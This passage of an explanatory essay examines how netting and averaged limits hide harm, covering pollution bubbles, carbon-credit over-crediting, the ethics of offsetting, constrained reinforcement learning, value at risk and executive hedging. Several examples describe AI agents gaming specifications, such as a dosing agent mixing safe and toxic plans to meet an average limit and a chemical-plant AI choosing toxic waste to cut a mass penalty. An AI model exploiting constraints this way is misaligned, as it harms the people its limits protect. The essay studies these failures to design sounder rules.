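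Economists liked the bubble because it lets a company make its cuts where they cost least. Suppose a plant has two chimneys, and removing a tonne of pollution costs $1,000 at one and $5,000 at the other. A rule that requires a cut of 10 tonnes at each costs the company $60,000. If the company can take all 20 tonnes from the cheaper chimney, it spends $20,000 for the same total. The regulator doesn't need to know either cost. It could also require a cut of 40 tonnes, and the company would still spend less than under the original rule.

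We can't tell from this saving whether the air is cleaner than it would have been under the stricter reading. Suppose a company is about to scrap a boiler that emits 100 tonnes a year. Under the bubble, it can use that reduction to install a new boiler that also emits 100. If a permit would have limited the new boiler to 20 tonnes, the bubble adds 80 tonnes a year to the air. But the EPA argued that requiring separate permits for each machine discouraged companies from replacing old, dirty equipment. If the company would have kept the old boiler running for another ten years to avoid the permit, the bubble adds no emissions during that time, and it reduces them if the new boiler emits less than the old one.

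### How much do carbon credits offset?

Carbon credits extend netting from a single plant to the whole world. A project that prevents greenhouse gas emissions, or removes gas from the air, sells credits for the tonnes it claims, and the buyer subtracts them from its own emissions. Greenhouse gases suit offsetting because they mix throughout the atmosphere, so it makes little difference where a project prevents or removes a tonne. The project must be *additional*, meaning it wouldn't have gone ahead without the money from credits.

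Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, compared the reductions that projects claimed with those independent researchers could find. They searched nearly 65,000 studies and kept only those that used experiments or careful comparisons with similar places, households or periods without a project. Fourteen studies covered 2,346 credit projects, which accounted for almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. Less than 16% of the credits from these projects represented real reductions.

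| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Distributing efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | no significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | no significant reduction |

If credits deliver only 16% of the reductions they claim, a company that emits 100 tonnes and buys 100 credits reports net emissions of zero but adds a net 84 tonnes to the atmosphere. It would need 625 such credits to cancel its emissions. The 16% figure covers only projects that researchers had studied, and Probst and colleagues found no suitable studies of waste management or industrial manufacturing. They attribute the shortfall partly to developers who pick favourable data or make unrealistic assumptions, and partly to adverse selection, in which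 the projects that gain most from generous rules are the most likely to join.

Newer studies of forests find a similar problem. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 forest protection projects in 12 tropical countries. It used synthetic controls, which combine data from several unprotected areas to approximate the protected one. Only 19% of project units met their reported targets, and the comparison supported 13.2% of the tradable credits. Tang and colleagues stress that many projects that missed their targets still did some good.

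Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, also found that most projects had reduced deforestation, but that together they had claimed 10.7 times the reduction that independent estimates justified. An invented example shows how both can be true. A developer predicts that loggers will clear 1,000 hectares without the project. With the project in place, they clear 100, so the developer claims to have saved 900. But a comparable unprotected forest loses only 184 hectares, which suggests that the project saved 84.

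A ratio of 10.7 means that about 9% of the claimed reduction was real, which is lower than the other two estimates for forests. The ratio is an aggregate, so large projects weigh heavily in it. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* says the study combined six evaluations of 44 projects, and that nine projects that had issued many credits accounted for much of the excess. Swinfield and colleagues trace the exaggeration to the choice of comparison areas and to modelling, not to the forest data. The developer's estimate of what would have happened without the project therefore matters more than the accuracy of the forest measurements.

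### Does it matter who benefits?

Even a genuine offset may protect different people from those the original action endangers. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished the goal of minimising rights violations from a constraint against committing them oneself. Suppose a mob will kill several people unless the authorities punish an innocent man. Someone with only the goal has a reason to punish him, but someone who accepts the constraint must refuse, even if more people then suffer. A net limit resembles the goal because it adds up harms regardless of who suffers them.

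*The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, by John, Askell and Wilkinson, gives a starker case. Marvin, who enjoys arson, burns down a house with a family of six inside, then gives a fire-safety charity enough money to prevent at least as many similar deaths. The total number of deaths doesn't rise, but his donation clearly doesn't make the arson permissible.

Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when a risky action can be made permissible by a second action that reduces risk. Their main example is a boater who releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, which on average causes one extra cancer death downstream. The table gives their verdicts on four ways the boater might make up for the release.

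| What else the boater does | Does it justify the trip? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 100 units from the same river | Yes | Nobody downstream faces more risk |
| Removes 100 units that the residents had already paid the boater to remove | No | The boater owed them that removal anyway |
| Pays a neighbour to cancel a trip that would have released 100 units | No | Preventing someone else's pollution earns no credit |
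| Removes 100 units from another river | Doubtful | Different people get the benefit |

The ban on credit for stopping a neighbour is the most disputed of these. Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, imagines a river that already contains 1,000 units. The boater can spend $100 to remove 100 units, but the neighbour will then go boating too, and the river will end up with 1,100. For the same money, the boater could pay the neighbour $50 to stay home and spend $50 to remove 50 units, leaving 1,050. Barry and Cullity's view permits the first plan and forbids the second, although the people downstream would prefer the second.

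Berkey proposes that the boater should spend at least as much as full removal would cost, in whatever way reduces the risk most. That way, the boater doesn't save money as a result of the neighbour's plan to do wrong. The same rule would make carbon offsetting much more expensive. Credits are cheap partly because so few people offset their emissions, and Berkey thinks a conscientious buyer shouldn't profit from that.

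In *Moral Offsetting*, Thomas Foerster argues that a good act can cancel the blame for a harmful one. He takes no side on whether it can also make the harmful act permissible, so he doesn't contradict Barry and Cullity. Someone who eats meat and later gives a kidney to a stranger may be no worse a person overall, provided that some concern for others motivated the gift. Foerster excludes cases in which the second act prevents the harm, such as when a parent leaves a child at football practice and picks her up afterwards. Closing the front door belongs with these cases, because the vase never breaks and there is no harm to make up for.

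Philosophers disagree about whether carbon offsetting is more like closing the door or Marvin's donation. John and colleagues argue that it resembles the donation because the weather is chaotic. Emitting gas over the Atlantic and capturing the same amount in the Congo Basin changes where storms form decades later, so some people die who would have lived and others live who would have died.

In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity reply to a similar objection from the philosopher Orri Stefánsson by describing a lottery. Someone is about to draw a numbered ball from a bag to decide who will suffer a harm, and you shake the bag. You have probably changed who will suffer, but you haven't worsened anyone's chances. They argue that a person who emits gas and removes as much at the right time also leaves everyone's chances unchanged, because nobody can foresee whom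 the altered weather will harm. Offsetting toxin in one river by removing it from another is different, because we know in advance which town will face more of it.

Trees used as an offset usually absorb carbon dioxide after the buyer has emitted it. Barry and Cullity start from an estimate that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. If the carbon dioxide would otherwise stay in the air for over 1,000 years and the offset comes a year late, the loss falls to about four hours.

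The lottery answers the worry about chaotic weather well, but the four-hour figure assumes that every credit removes a full tonne. If only 16% of the credits are real, about five of the six months remain. Barry and Cullity's defence also covers only offsets that remove gas from the air. Most of the project types that Probst and colleagues assessed prevent emissions instead, which is closer to paying the neighbour to stay at home.

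### Conditions for sound netting

A rule should let one effect offset another only when the effect being offset is a harm. The agent that puts a vase back on the belt undoes a benefit, and better accounting would not make that worthwhile. When an agent offsets a harm, three conditions determine whether people are as safe as the net count indicates.

A rule should allow one effect to make up for another only if the harms are interchangeable. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of its waste. The system may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Weighting each substance by its toxicity would help, but somebody has to choose the weights. Even two kilograms of the same substance are not interchangeable if one of them pushes a river past the concentration that kills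 fish.

The offset must also be real and must not be something that would have happened anyway. Designers can check this in a gridworld by rerunning the world without the action. This isn't possible with a real forest, so Swinfield and colleagues recommend issuing credits only after measuring what happened and comparing it with a credible estimate of what would otherwise have happened. A reduction that the agent already owed to someone shouldn't count either, as with the boater whom the residents had paid.

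Finally, the offset must protect the same people. According to an article on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, US regulators did not allow a nuclear power station to release more radiation in exchange for paying local dentists to reduce emissions from their old X-ray machines. Such a trade might lower the total dose in the town, and a regulator who cared only about the number of cancers would approve it. But it would benefit the dentists' patients while putting the people living next to the power station at greater risk.

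## Can a safe average or a rare loss hide dangerous behaviour?

A limit on an average can fail when a single bad case is enough to cause harm. A plant could meet a weekly average limit by releasing the whole week's poison on Monday. Similarly, a patient who receives a toxic dose isn't helped by other patients' low doses.

Many safe-learning systems use a limit of this kind. Researchers usually write the problem as a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). An agent moves among states, and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. It acts in *episodes*, which are separate runs of a fixed number of steps. Each step brings a reward r and a cost c. For a policy π, let V_r(π) be the expected total reward in an episode and V_c(π) the expected total cost. The agent's problem is to

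maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d.

The policy may choose its actions at random, so the expectation averages over the agent's random choices as well as the uncertainty in the world.

### Mixing a harmless policy with a dangerous one

Suppose a machine chooses drug doses, and treating one patient is one episode. The drug is toxic above 40 mg, so the designers leave a margin by limiting the expected dose to 20 mg. The machine can choose from three plans.

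| Plan | Dose | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 mg | 6 |
| Moderate | 20 mg | 6.5 |
| Aggressive | 60 mg | 10 |

The machine does better by giving a random fifth of patients the aggressive plan and the rest the cautious one than by picking the moderate plan its designers expect. The expected dose is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 mg and the expected reward is 6.8, but one patient in five is poisoned. With a limit of 35 mg, which is still below the toxic level, the machine would poison half the patients.

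The rule helps somewhat, because without it everyone would get 60 mg. But the designers set the limit well below the toxic dose and expected no one to get a toxic dose. The machine gains by mixing the extremes whenever the moderate plan earns less than a mix with the same average dose. If the moderate plan earned 7, the machine would use it for everyone.

Mixtures like this are normal in CMDPs. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) note in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the best policy may have to be random. Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024) report in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* that, with N limits, some optimal policy makes at most N random decisions, and that any random policy is equivalent to picking a non-random one at the start of each episode. With a single limit, the agent therefore needs at most two non-random policies and a set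 probability of choosing each. If the limit binds, one of the two usually exceeds it. That may be harmless, as it would be if the two policies gave doses of 15 mg and 25 mg.

### Cancellation during learning

A learning agent doesn't know the costs in advance, so it changes its policy as it goes. Let πₖ be its policy in episode k, and let gₖ = V_c(πₖ) − d be the amount by which that policy exceeds the limit. A negative gₖ means the policy has room to spare. Over K episodes,

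signed violation = Σₖ gₖ

strong violation = Σₖ max(gₖ, 0).

The signed version, also called weak, lets a cautious episode cancel an unsafe one. The strong version keeps only the positive part of each gₖ, so nothing cancels. Researchers measure *regret*, the reward lost compared with the best policy that obeys the limit, in the same two ways. Signed regret can be negative, because an agent that breaks the limit can earn more than any agent that obeys it.

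*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) gives an example in which gₖ alternates between +ε and −ε. The signed violation never exceeds ε, however long the agent runs, but the agent is over the limit half the time, and its strong violation after T rounds is εT/2.

A claim of "zero constraint violation" can therefore be weaker than it sounds. Zhou and colleagues prove zero violation for their own algorithm and list it for several others, but they define violation as the signed sum. However, they separately prove that their algorithm's final policy will very probably meet the limit.

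### Why the policy swings

Most practical algorithms enforce the limit by putting a price λ on cost. The agent tries to maximise V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d), and after each episode the algorithm adjusts the price:

λₖ₊₁ = max(λₖ + η gₖ, 0).

The price rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is below it. The step size η sets how fast the price changes. A *dual* algorithm finds the best policy for each new price, while a *primal-dual* algorithm saves computation by moving the policy only part of the way toward it.

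In the drug example, the aggressive plan is best when the penalty λ is below 0.08 per milligram, and the cautious plan is best above that. No penalty makes the moderate plan best. Suppose a dual algorithm starts at λ = 0.075 with η = 0.001.

| Patient | Price λ | Dose | g | Signed violation so far | Strong violation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 60 mg | +40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 10 mg | −10 | 30 | 40 |
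| 3 | 0.105 | 10 mg | −10 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 10 mg | −10 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 10 mg | −10 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 0.075 | 60 mg | +40 | 40 | 80 |

The cycle then repeats forever. After 1,000 patients, the signed violation is zero, the strong violation is 8,000, and 200 people have received a toxic dose.

The signed figure looks excellent because the price keeps a running total of it. Each update makes λₖ₊₁ at least λₖ + ηgₖ, and adding these up over all episodes gives

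Σₖ gₖ ≤ (λ_K₊₁ − λ₁)/η.

So if the price stays within bounds, the signed violation does too, whatever happened to individual patients along the way.

Better knowledge of the drug would not stop the swings. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the dual method can oscillate even when the problem is fixed and fully known. A primal-dual algorithm changes its policy more gradually, but it can still overshoot. The penalty for exceeding the limit keeps rising while the policy is over it, so the penalty is too high by the time the policy comes back under.

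The swings also matter after training, because someone who stops at a random moment and deploys the latest policy has a one-in-five chance of deploying the aggressive plan. The usual guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from the whole training run. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) reports that most guarantees for primal-dual methods still apply to averages, mixtures or weak regret, and not to the final policy.

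### Algorithms that count only the overshoots

Efroni and colleagues compared two families of algorithm. The first plans each episode by *linear programming*, which finds the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities. Its strong violation grows only like √K over K episodes, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero. It assumes only that some policy meets the limit. But one version needs on the order of S²HA variables for S states, H steps and A actions. With 1,000 states, 100 steps and 10 actions, the algorithm has to solve a new program with around a billion variables for every episode. A second version needs about a million.

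Their second family, a dual and a primal-dual algorithm, needs much less computation. For these algorithms they could prove the √K bound only for the signed violation, and they had to assume *Slater's condition*, that some policy stays strictly below the limit. They believed that the weaker result reflected how the algorithms behave rather than a gap in the proof, and left open whether any method that needs little computation could do better.

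Müller and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2023. Their algorithm adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess, so the agent no longer jumps from one extreme to the other. This keeps the strong violation to order √K, but the algorithm must be given a strictly safe policy and its safety margin. The agent repeats that policy at the start, while it learns about its surroundings. Each later update takes more computation than in the dual algorithm, and the paper reports no experiments.

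*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gave the first primal-dual method with a strong guarantee. The method damps the swings by rewarding the policy for staying somewhat random and pulling the weight on the safety penalty towards zero. A strictly safe policy has to exist, but it needn't be known in advance. The bound over K episodes is of order K^0.93, which is weak. If the strong violation is at most B, at most B/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. With a million episodes and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, a √K bound would allow 10,000 bad episodes, or 1%. The K^0.93 bound allows 3.8 million, more than the number of episodes, so it rules nothing out at this scale.

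*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to √K with an efficient method. It replaced the gradually changing penalty weight with one that is zero when the current policy appears to meet the limit and a fixed high value when it doesn't, so the agent can't use earlier caution to offset later violations. To set the high value, the algorithm has to know how far below the limit the safest policy can stay.

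*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) went further by using a safety margin that shrinks over time. The agent aims below the true limit at first, so the total of its overshoots hardly grows with the number of episodes.

Pandit and colleagues treat a simpler problem, the *contextual bandit*, in which the agent sees a situation, makes one choice and observes the result. Their algorithm recalculates the price each round, choosing the smallest one that brings the estimated cost within the limit, so past caution does not affect it. The method assumes that the true rewards and costs belong to a known family of candidate functions, and it must be given the margin in Slater's condition.

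| Work | Violation it bounds | Growth | What it assumes about safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | Strong | √K | One meets the limit |
| Efroni and colleagues, dual and primal-dual | Signed | √K | One is strictly below the limit |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | Strong | √K | A strictly safe one and its margin are known |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | Strong | K^0.93 | One is strictly below the limit |
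| Stradi and colleagues | Strong | √K | One is strictly below, by a known margin |
| Pandit and colleagues, bandits only | Strong | √K, for a finite family of candidates | One is strictly below, by a known margin |

These bounds hold with high probability and omit logarithmic factors. All but the last apply to problems with a finite number of states. None of them guarantees zero strong violation, because an agent that starts with no information can learn that an action is unsafe only by trying it.

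### Do the swings happen in practice?

Müller and colleagues compared their 2024 method with the standard primal-dual algorithm in a small random environment with five states, five actions and five steps. They tried six settings of each algorithm, ran each setting five times for 4,000 episodes, and reported the best. The standard algorithm did better on the signed measure but worse on the strong one, because it was still swinging above the limit at the end of training. Changing its learning rate made the swings faster or slower but no smaller.

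They built this environment so that reward and safety were almost exactly opposed. When reward and safety are unrelated, the agent can easily satisfy the limit and the swings don't appear. They argue that conflict is the realistic case, since nobody writes a limit for something the agent had no reason to do. They also had to tune their algorithm by hand, because the settings from their proof would have taken too many episodes to show a benefit.

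Pandit and colleagues tested two more realistic tasks. In one, the agent picks one of six controllers to fly a simulated drone to a height of one metre, and the drone is allowed to overshoot by up to 1.75 cm on average. In the other, it picks one of eight thermostat schedules for a simulated building, with a limit on average discomfort. Strong violation was six to nine times lower than with two methods that let past caution offset later violations. On the drone task, regret was also lower, at 57 compared with 94 and 88.

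Cancellation explains only part of that gap. The older methods started with a penalty of zero and took about 10,000 drone flights to find the right one, while the new method took fewer than 1,000. This search accounted for more than half of the older methods' violation on the drone. Afterwards, their policies still crossed the limit about four times as often as the new method's on the drone and nine times as often in the building.

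### A coin toss has no strong violation

Strong violation still relies on an average, because gₖ compares the limit with the *expected* cost of a policy. Suppose the drug machine instead tosses its weighted coin for every patient. Its expected dose is then exactly 20 mg each time, so gₖ is zero in every episode and the strong violation is also zero, even though the machine still poisons one patient in five.

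An algorithm that converges doesn't help these patients, because the coin toss is the best policy the CMDP allows and is therefore what a successful algorithm learns. Taking the positive part prevents cancellation between episodes but not within them.

Averaging over situations can hide danger in a similar way. In the main problem Pandit and colleagues study, the agent may exceed the limit in some situations if it stays under it in others. For example, a thermostat could leave a building freezing in January if it stayed well under the limit in May. They also prove the same rates for a stricter version, in which the limit applies to each situation separately. This result assumes an option that is safe in every situation, but it holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. The limit still applies only to the average over the agent's coin toss.

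To count the excess doses from the coin toss, a designer has to take the positive part before averaging, and limit E[max(dose − 20, 0)] instead of max(E[dose] − 20, 0). The coin toss then scores 0.2 × 40 = 8, and the moderate plan scores zero. If the limit is zero, the machine has to give everyone the moderate plan, and its reward falls from 6.8 to 6.5. Pandit and colleagues note that clipping costs this way removes cancellation, but they don't adopt it because it is a different and more pessimistic constraint. The more pessimistic constraint is the one that matches the harm from a drug with a toxic threshold.

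### Hiding a ruinous loss in the last 1%

Banks and funds often limit the chance of a large loss instead of the average loss. The best-known measure is *value at risk* (VaR). If L is the loss over some period, the 99% value at risk is the smallest amount ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ 0.99. A $10 million limit on VaR requires the loss to be no more than $10 million with a probability of at least 99%. It does not restrict how large the loss may be the rest of the time.

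Suppose a fund has capital of $100 million and a limit of $10 million on its 99% value at risk over a year. Its investments gain $4 million in 95% of years and lose $12 million in the other 5%, so it is over the limit. The fund then sells insurance against a disaster that has a 0.9% chance of happening, always in one of the bad years. It collects $3 million in premiums and would have to pay out $200 million if the disaster happened.

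| Probability | Result before, $ million | Result after, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +4 | +7 |
| 4.1% | −12 | −9 |
| 0.9% | −12 | −209 |
| **99% value at risk** | **12** | **9** |

The fund now passes and earns more in an ordinary year, but it can be expected to go bankrupt about once in 110 years. Selling twice as much insurance would improve its value at risk to $6 million. The premium offsets a moderate loss that value at risk counts, while the insurance exposes the fund to a huge loss that it does not count.

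### Investors who leave the worst states uninsured

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models an investor who must keep final wealth above a floor with a given probability, and who can buy protection against any state of the market. The investor wants the best result this limit allows, and need not intend to deceive a regulator. Protection costs most, relative to its probability of paying out, in the states where everyone is poor, so the investor insures the moderately bad states and leaves the worst ones uninsured.

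A three-state version with invented numbers shows the effect. An investor has $100 and logarithmic utility, which means they care equally about equal percentage changes in wealth. The rule requires their wealth to be at least $80 with 99% probability.

| State | Probability | Price today of $1 in that state | Wealth with no rule | Wealth under the rule | Wealth if insured in every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
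| Ordinary | 90% | $0.77 | $116.9 | $109.9 | $106.0 |
| Bad | 9% | $0.18 | $50 | $80 | $80 |
| Worst | 1% | $0.05 | $20 | $18.8 | $80 |

A dollar in the bad state costs twice its expected payout, and a dollar in the worst state costs five times its expected payout. The rule lets the investor leave the worst state unprotected, because it is the only one rare enough to be exempt. To pay for the $80 in the bad state, the investor gives up wealth in the other two states. The rule therefore leaves the investor slightly poorer in the worst state than having no rule would.

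Basak and Shapiro found that investors under such a limit often hold more risky assets than unrestricted investors, and lose more when losses occur. When many investors in a market follow the rule, prices also swing more as the market falls. These results come from an idealised market in which the investor can trade continuously and knows all the probabilities. They show that the rule creates the incentive, but not how often real funds act on it. Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected size of the loss instead, which gives investors a reason to insure against the worst outcomes too.

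### Expected shortfall

*Expected shortfall*, also known as conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst cases. At the 97.5% level, it averages over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For the fund above, it is $12 million before the insurance sale. Afterwards, the worst 2.5% consists of the 0.9% chance of losing $209 million and a 1.6% chance of losing $9 million, so the expected shortfall is

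(0.9 × 209 + 1.6 × 9)/2.5 = $81 million.

A measure that improved from 12 to 9 has become one that jumps from 12 to 81. Expected shortfall can also be written as

ES = min over z of { z + E[max(L − z, 0)]/(1 − α) },

where α is the level, here 0.975. This is the same repair as clipping the drug doses. It takes the positive part of each outcome before averaging, so good years can't cancel the disaster. Unlike value at risk, it also never makes a set of separate accounts look safer in total than the same positions held together.

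The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5% in its 2016 rules on market risk, because the older measure didn't capture losses in the tail. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two figures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. The change therefore makes little difference to a bank with ordinary risks, but a large difference to one that has sold disaster insurance. The committee kept value at risk for checking banks' models against their daily results, since it is easy to count the days on which a loss exceeded a threshold.

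Expected shortfall still averages the losses within the tail. One fund might lose $81 million in each of its worst 2.5% of years. Another might lose $2,025 million in 0.1% of years and nothing in the rest. Both have an expected shortfall of $81 million, but if each has $100 million of capital, only the second can lose all of it.

Expected shortfall also depends on knowing the probabilities. A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 2.5% is about six days. A disaster that strikes on one day in 1,000 will be missing from 78% of one-year records, and a bank that estimates its expected shortfall from one of those records will leave the disaster out.

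### Tail limits for learning agents

Designers can put the same limits on a learning agent. A *chance constraint* requires P(C > b) ≤ δ, where C is the actual cost of an episode, b is a threshold and δ is a small probability. This is equivalent to a value-at-risk limit, so an agent can evade it in the same way. If the drug machine must keep the chance of a dose above 40 mg at or below 1%, it can still give one patient in 100 the aggressive plan, and it can raise that patient's dose to 600 mg if a larger dose earns more reward.

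Under a limit on expected shortfall, the size of the dose matters. Suppose the average of the highest 1% of doses must be at most 40 mg. The machine can then give 60 mg to six patients in 1,000, or 600 mg to about one in 2,000, with 10 mg for everyone else. This is far fewer than the 200 in 1,000 it poisoned under the original limit on the expected dose, but it can still offset a few very large doses with small ones in the same 1%.

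Only an upper limit on every dose rules out poisoning, and the machine can stay within that limit because it sets the dose itself. In the drone test by Pandit and colleagues, however, random forces push the drone, so a controller may be unable to guarantee a maximum overshoot. The designer then has to accept some probability of a bad outcome and decide how much its severity should matter.

Work on newer algorithms hasn't yet settled that choice. The strong guarantees of 2026 apply to a policy's expected cost, and *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* lists safety in every episode as a separate requirement. Tail limits are also harder to learn from experience. If a policy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in each episode, an agent that tries it for 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of never seeing one.

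## How do people keep a required financial position but cancel its effect?

Some rules require people to bear a risk rather than limit it. A company may require its chief executive to own shares, so that a bad decision costs the executive money too. Regulators may require a lender that sells its loans to keep a slice of them, so that it has a reason to lend carefully. These rules count the position someone holds, but the position influences their behaviour only through their *exposure*, meaning how much they gain or lose when the company or the loans do well or badly. People can keep the position and get rid of the exposure by hedging.

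### Owning shares without the risk

Suppose a chief executive must hold 100,000 shares trading at $100 each. If the price falls to $40, she loses $6 million. To protect herself, she buys *put options*, which give her the right to sell the shares for $95 each a year from now. She pays for them by selling *call options*, which give someone else the right to buy her shares for $116 each on the same date. If the puts and calls cost the same, the arrangement is a *zero-cost collar*. Under the standard pricing formula, each option is worth between $7.50 and $7.70 per share, assuming no dividends, an interest rate of 4% and a volatility of 30% a year.

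| Share price after a year | Value of the shares alone | Value with the collar |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $4.0 million | $9.5 million |
| $80 | $8.0 million | $9.5 million |
| $100 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| $116 | $11.6 million | $11.6 million |
| $150 | $15.0 million | $11.6 million |

The executive still owns 100,000 shares, so she meets the requirement, but she can lose at most $500,000. Just after she sets up the collar, a small change in the share price affects her about as much as if she owned 26,000 shares. She could remove more risk by raising the floor, but she would then have to accept a lower ceiling to keep the cost at zero, as GlobalCapital's *Introduction To Collar Analytics* explains.

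The collar can also give her a reason to take bad risks. Suppose a project is equally likely to send the share price to $40 or $150. It would cost shareholders $5 a share on average, so an executive who held the shares without the collar would lose an average of $500,000. With the collar, she loses $500,000 if the project fails and gains $1.6 million if it succeeds, so she makes an average of $550,000 from a project that shareholders should reject.

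### Who hedges, and what happens next?

In an early example from 1994, Bankers Trust arranged a swap for Lorne Weil, chief executive of the betting equipment maker Autotote. *Insiders' Use of Hedging Instruments* (Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy, 2009) reports that the bank took over the gains and losses on 500,000 of his shares, worth $13.4 million, and paid him interest instead. The share price then fell by 20%, which would have cost him about $2.7 million without the swap.

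A 1997 tax law treated such swaps as sales, which made the tax due immediately. Most insiders switched to other hedges that still let them defer tax. One was the *prepaid variable forward*, in which an insider receives cash now and promises to deliver shares later, with the number of shares depending on their price. Another was the *exchange fund*, in which insiders from different companies pool their shares and each owns part of the pool.

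Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon (2001), in *Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars*, found that collars and swaps generally involved high-ranking insiders and effectively reduced their ownership by about 25% on average. The collar in the example would produce about the same reduction for an insider who used it on a third of their shares.

The 2009 draft study covered more than 2,000 hedges by over 1,000 insiders between 1996 and 2006. The table shows its averages, with returns measured against companies of similar size in the same industry.

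| Type of hedge | Share of ownership hedged | Return in the year before | Return in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-cost collar | 31% | +40% | −22% |
| Prepaid variable forward | 28% | +17% | −8% |
| Exchange fund | 9% | +37% | +11% |

The tendency of share prices to fall back after a steep rise does not seem to explain the losses that followed the collars, because the exchange funds also followed a steep rise and those shares kept going up. An exchange fund can take months to set up because many insiders have to agree on the terms, so it is a poor way to act on bad news. Companies whose insiders used collars or forwards were also more likely to face shareholder lawsuits and to correct their earnings later.

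The published version, *Why Do Insiders Hedge Their Ownership?* (Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy, 2015), concluded that insiders' use of collars and forwards looked like strategic timing, while they used exchange funds mainly to diversify. This is good evidence that some insiders hedged because they expected the share price to fall. It doesn't show whether hedging made them run their companies worse, which an ownership requirement is supposed to prevent.

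### Disclosure or a ban?

The United States relies mainly on disclosure. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2018, listed companies must describe their policies on hedging by employees and directors when they ask shareholders to elect a board. A company without a policy must say so or state that it generally permits hedging. The rule doesn't require companies to forbid hedging.

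Shareholders can put pressure on a board that allows hedging. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, treats hedging by executives as a reason to vote against the directors responsible. Insiders must also report their own trades, but in the period Bettis and colleagues studied, insiders reported many hedges in footnotes, where they were harder to find than ordinary sales.

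The European Union is stricter with bankers whose decisions can put their bank at risk. Its main banking directive generally requires banks to pay at least half of these bankers' bonuses in shares or similar instruments and to hold back at least 40% of each bonus for several years. The bankers must promise not to use personal hedges or insurance to undermine these arrangements. Britain has a similar ban, and its Prudential Regulation Authority also requires banks to have effective ways of making sure staff keep the promise.

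A ban is clearer than disclosure, but harder to enforce. An employer can check its own records for a collar on its shares, but it may never learn that a banker has bet against a rival bank through an account elsewhere. If the two banks' shares usually move together, that bet cancels much of the banker's exposure to the employer's shares without involving them directly.

### Why permit any hedging?

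Executives' savings and careers often both depend on one company. If they can't reduce that risk privately, they may reduce it by making the company too cautious. Suppose a project is equally likely to raise the share price by 40% or cut it by 30%. It adds 5% on average, so shareholders with money in many companies would want it to go ahead.

An executive who has all her wealth in the shares might still reject it. With the logarithmic utility used earlier for the investor, she compares √(1.4 × 0.7), or about 0.99, with 1 for doing nothing. If she completely hedges half her shares, the first figure rises to √(1.2 × 0.85), or about 1.01, and she accepts. The hedge therefore brings her interests closer to those of the shareholders.

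Bettis and colleagues mention another reason for boards to allow hedging. When a company's shares are overpriced, an executive who owns many of them may be tempted to do something harmful to keep the price up. A review of a case study in CFA Institute's *The Ethics of Hedging by Executives* (2013) also approves of its balanced treatment of executives who want to manage their risk.

A board that wants an executive to bear less risk can require her to own fewer shares, and everyone could then see how much she had at stake. Hedging is easier to justify when it removes a risk unrelated to her work. If the whole stock market drops by 25%, her shares will probably drop too, however well she has managed the company. A bet against a broad market index would protect her from much of that loss but leave her exposed to her own mistakes.

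### Lenders who must keep some of the risk

Regulators use the same distinction in *securitisation*, in which a lender bundles loans together and sells investors the right to the repayments. A lender that sells every loan has little reason to care whether the borrowers can repay. After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators therefore required the company organising the deal, called the *sponsor*, to keep at least 5% of the *credit risk*, the risk that borrowers won't repay. Some deals are exempt, including those made up entirely of certain safer home loans. The European Union also has a 5% requirement and bans lenders from hedging the credit risk in the part they keep.

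The US rule, Regulation RR, prohibits a hedge if its payments are "materially related to the credit risk" of the particular loans or securities in the deal and it reduces the sponsor's exposure to that risk. Sponsors may still hedge against general movements in interest rates, exchange rates or house prices.

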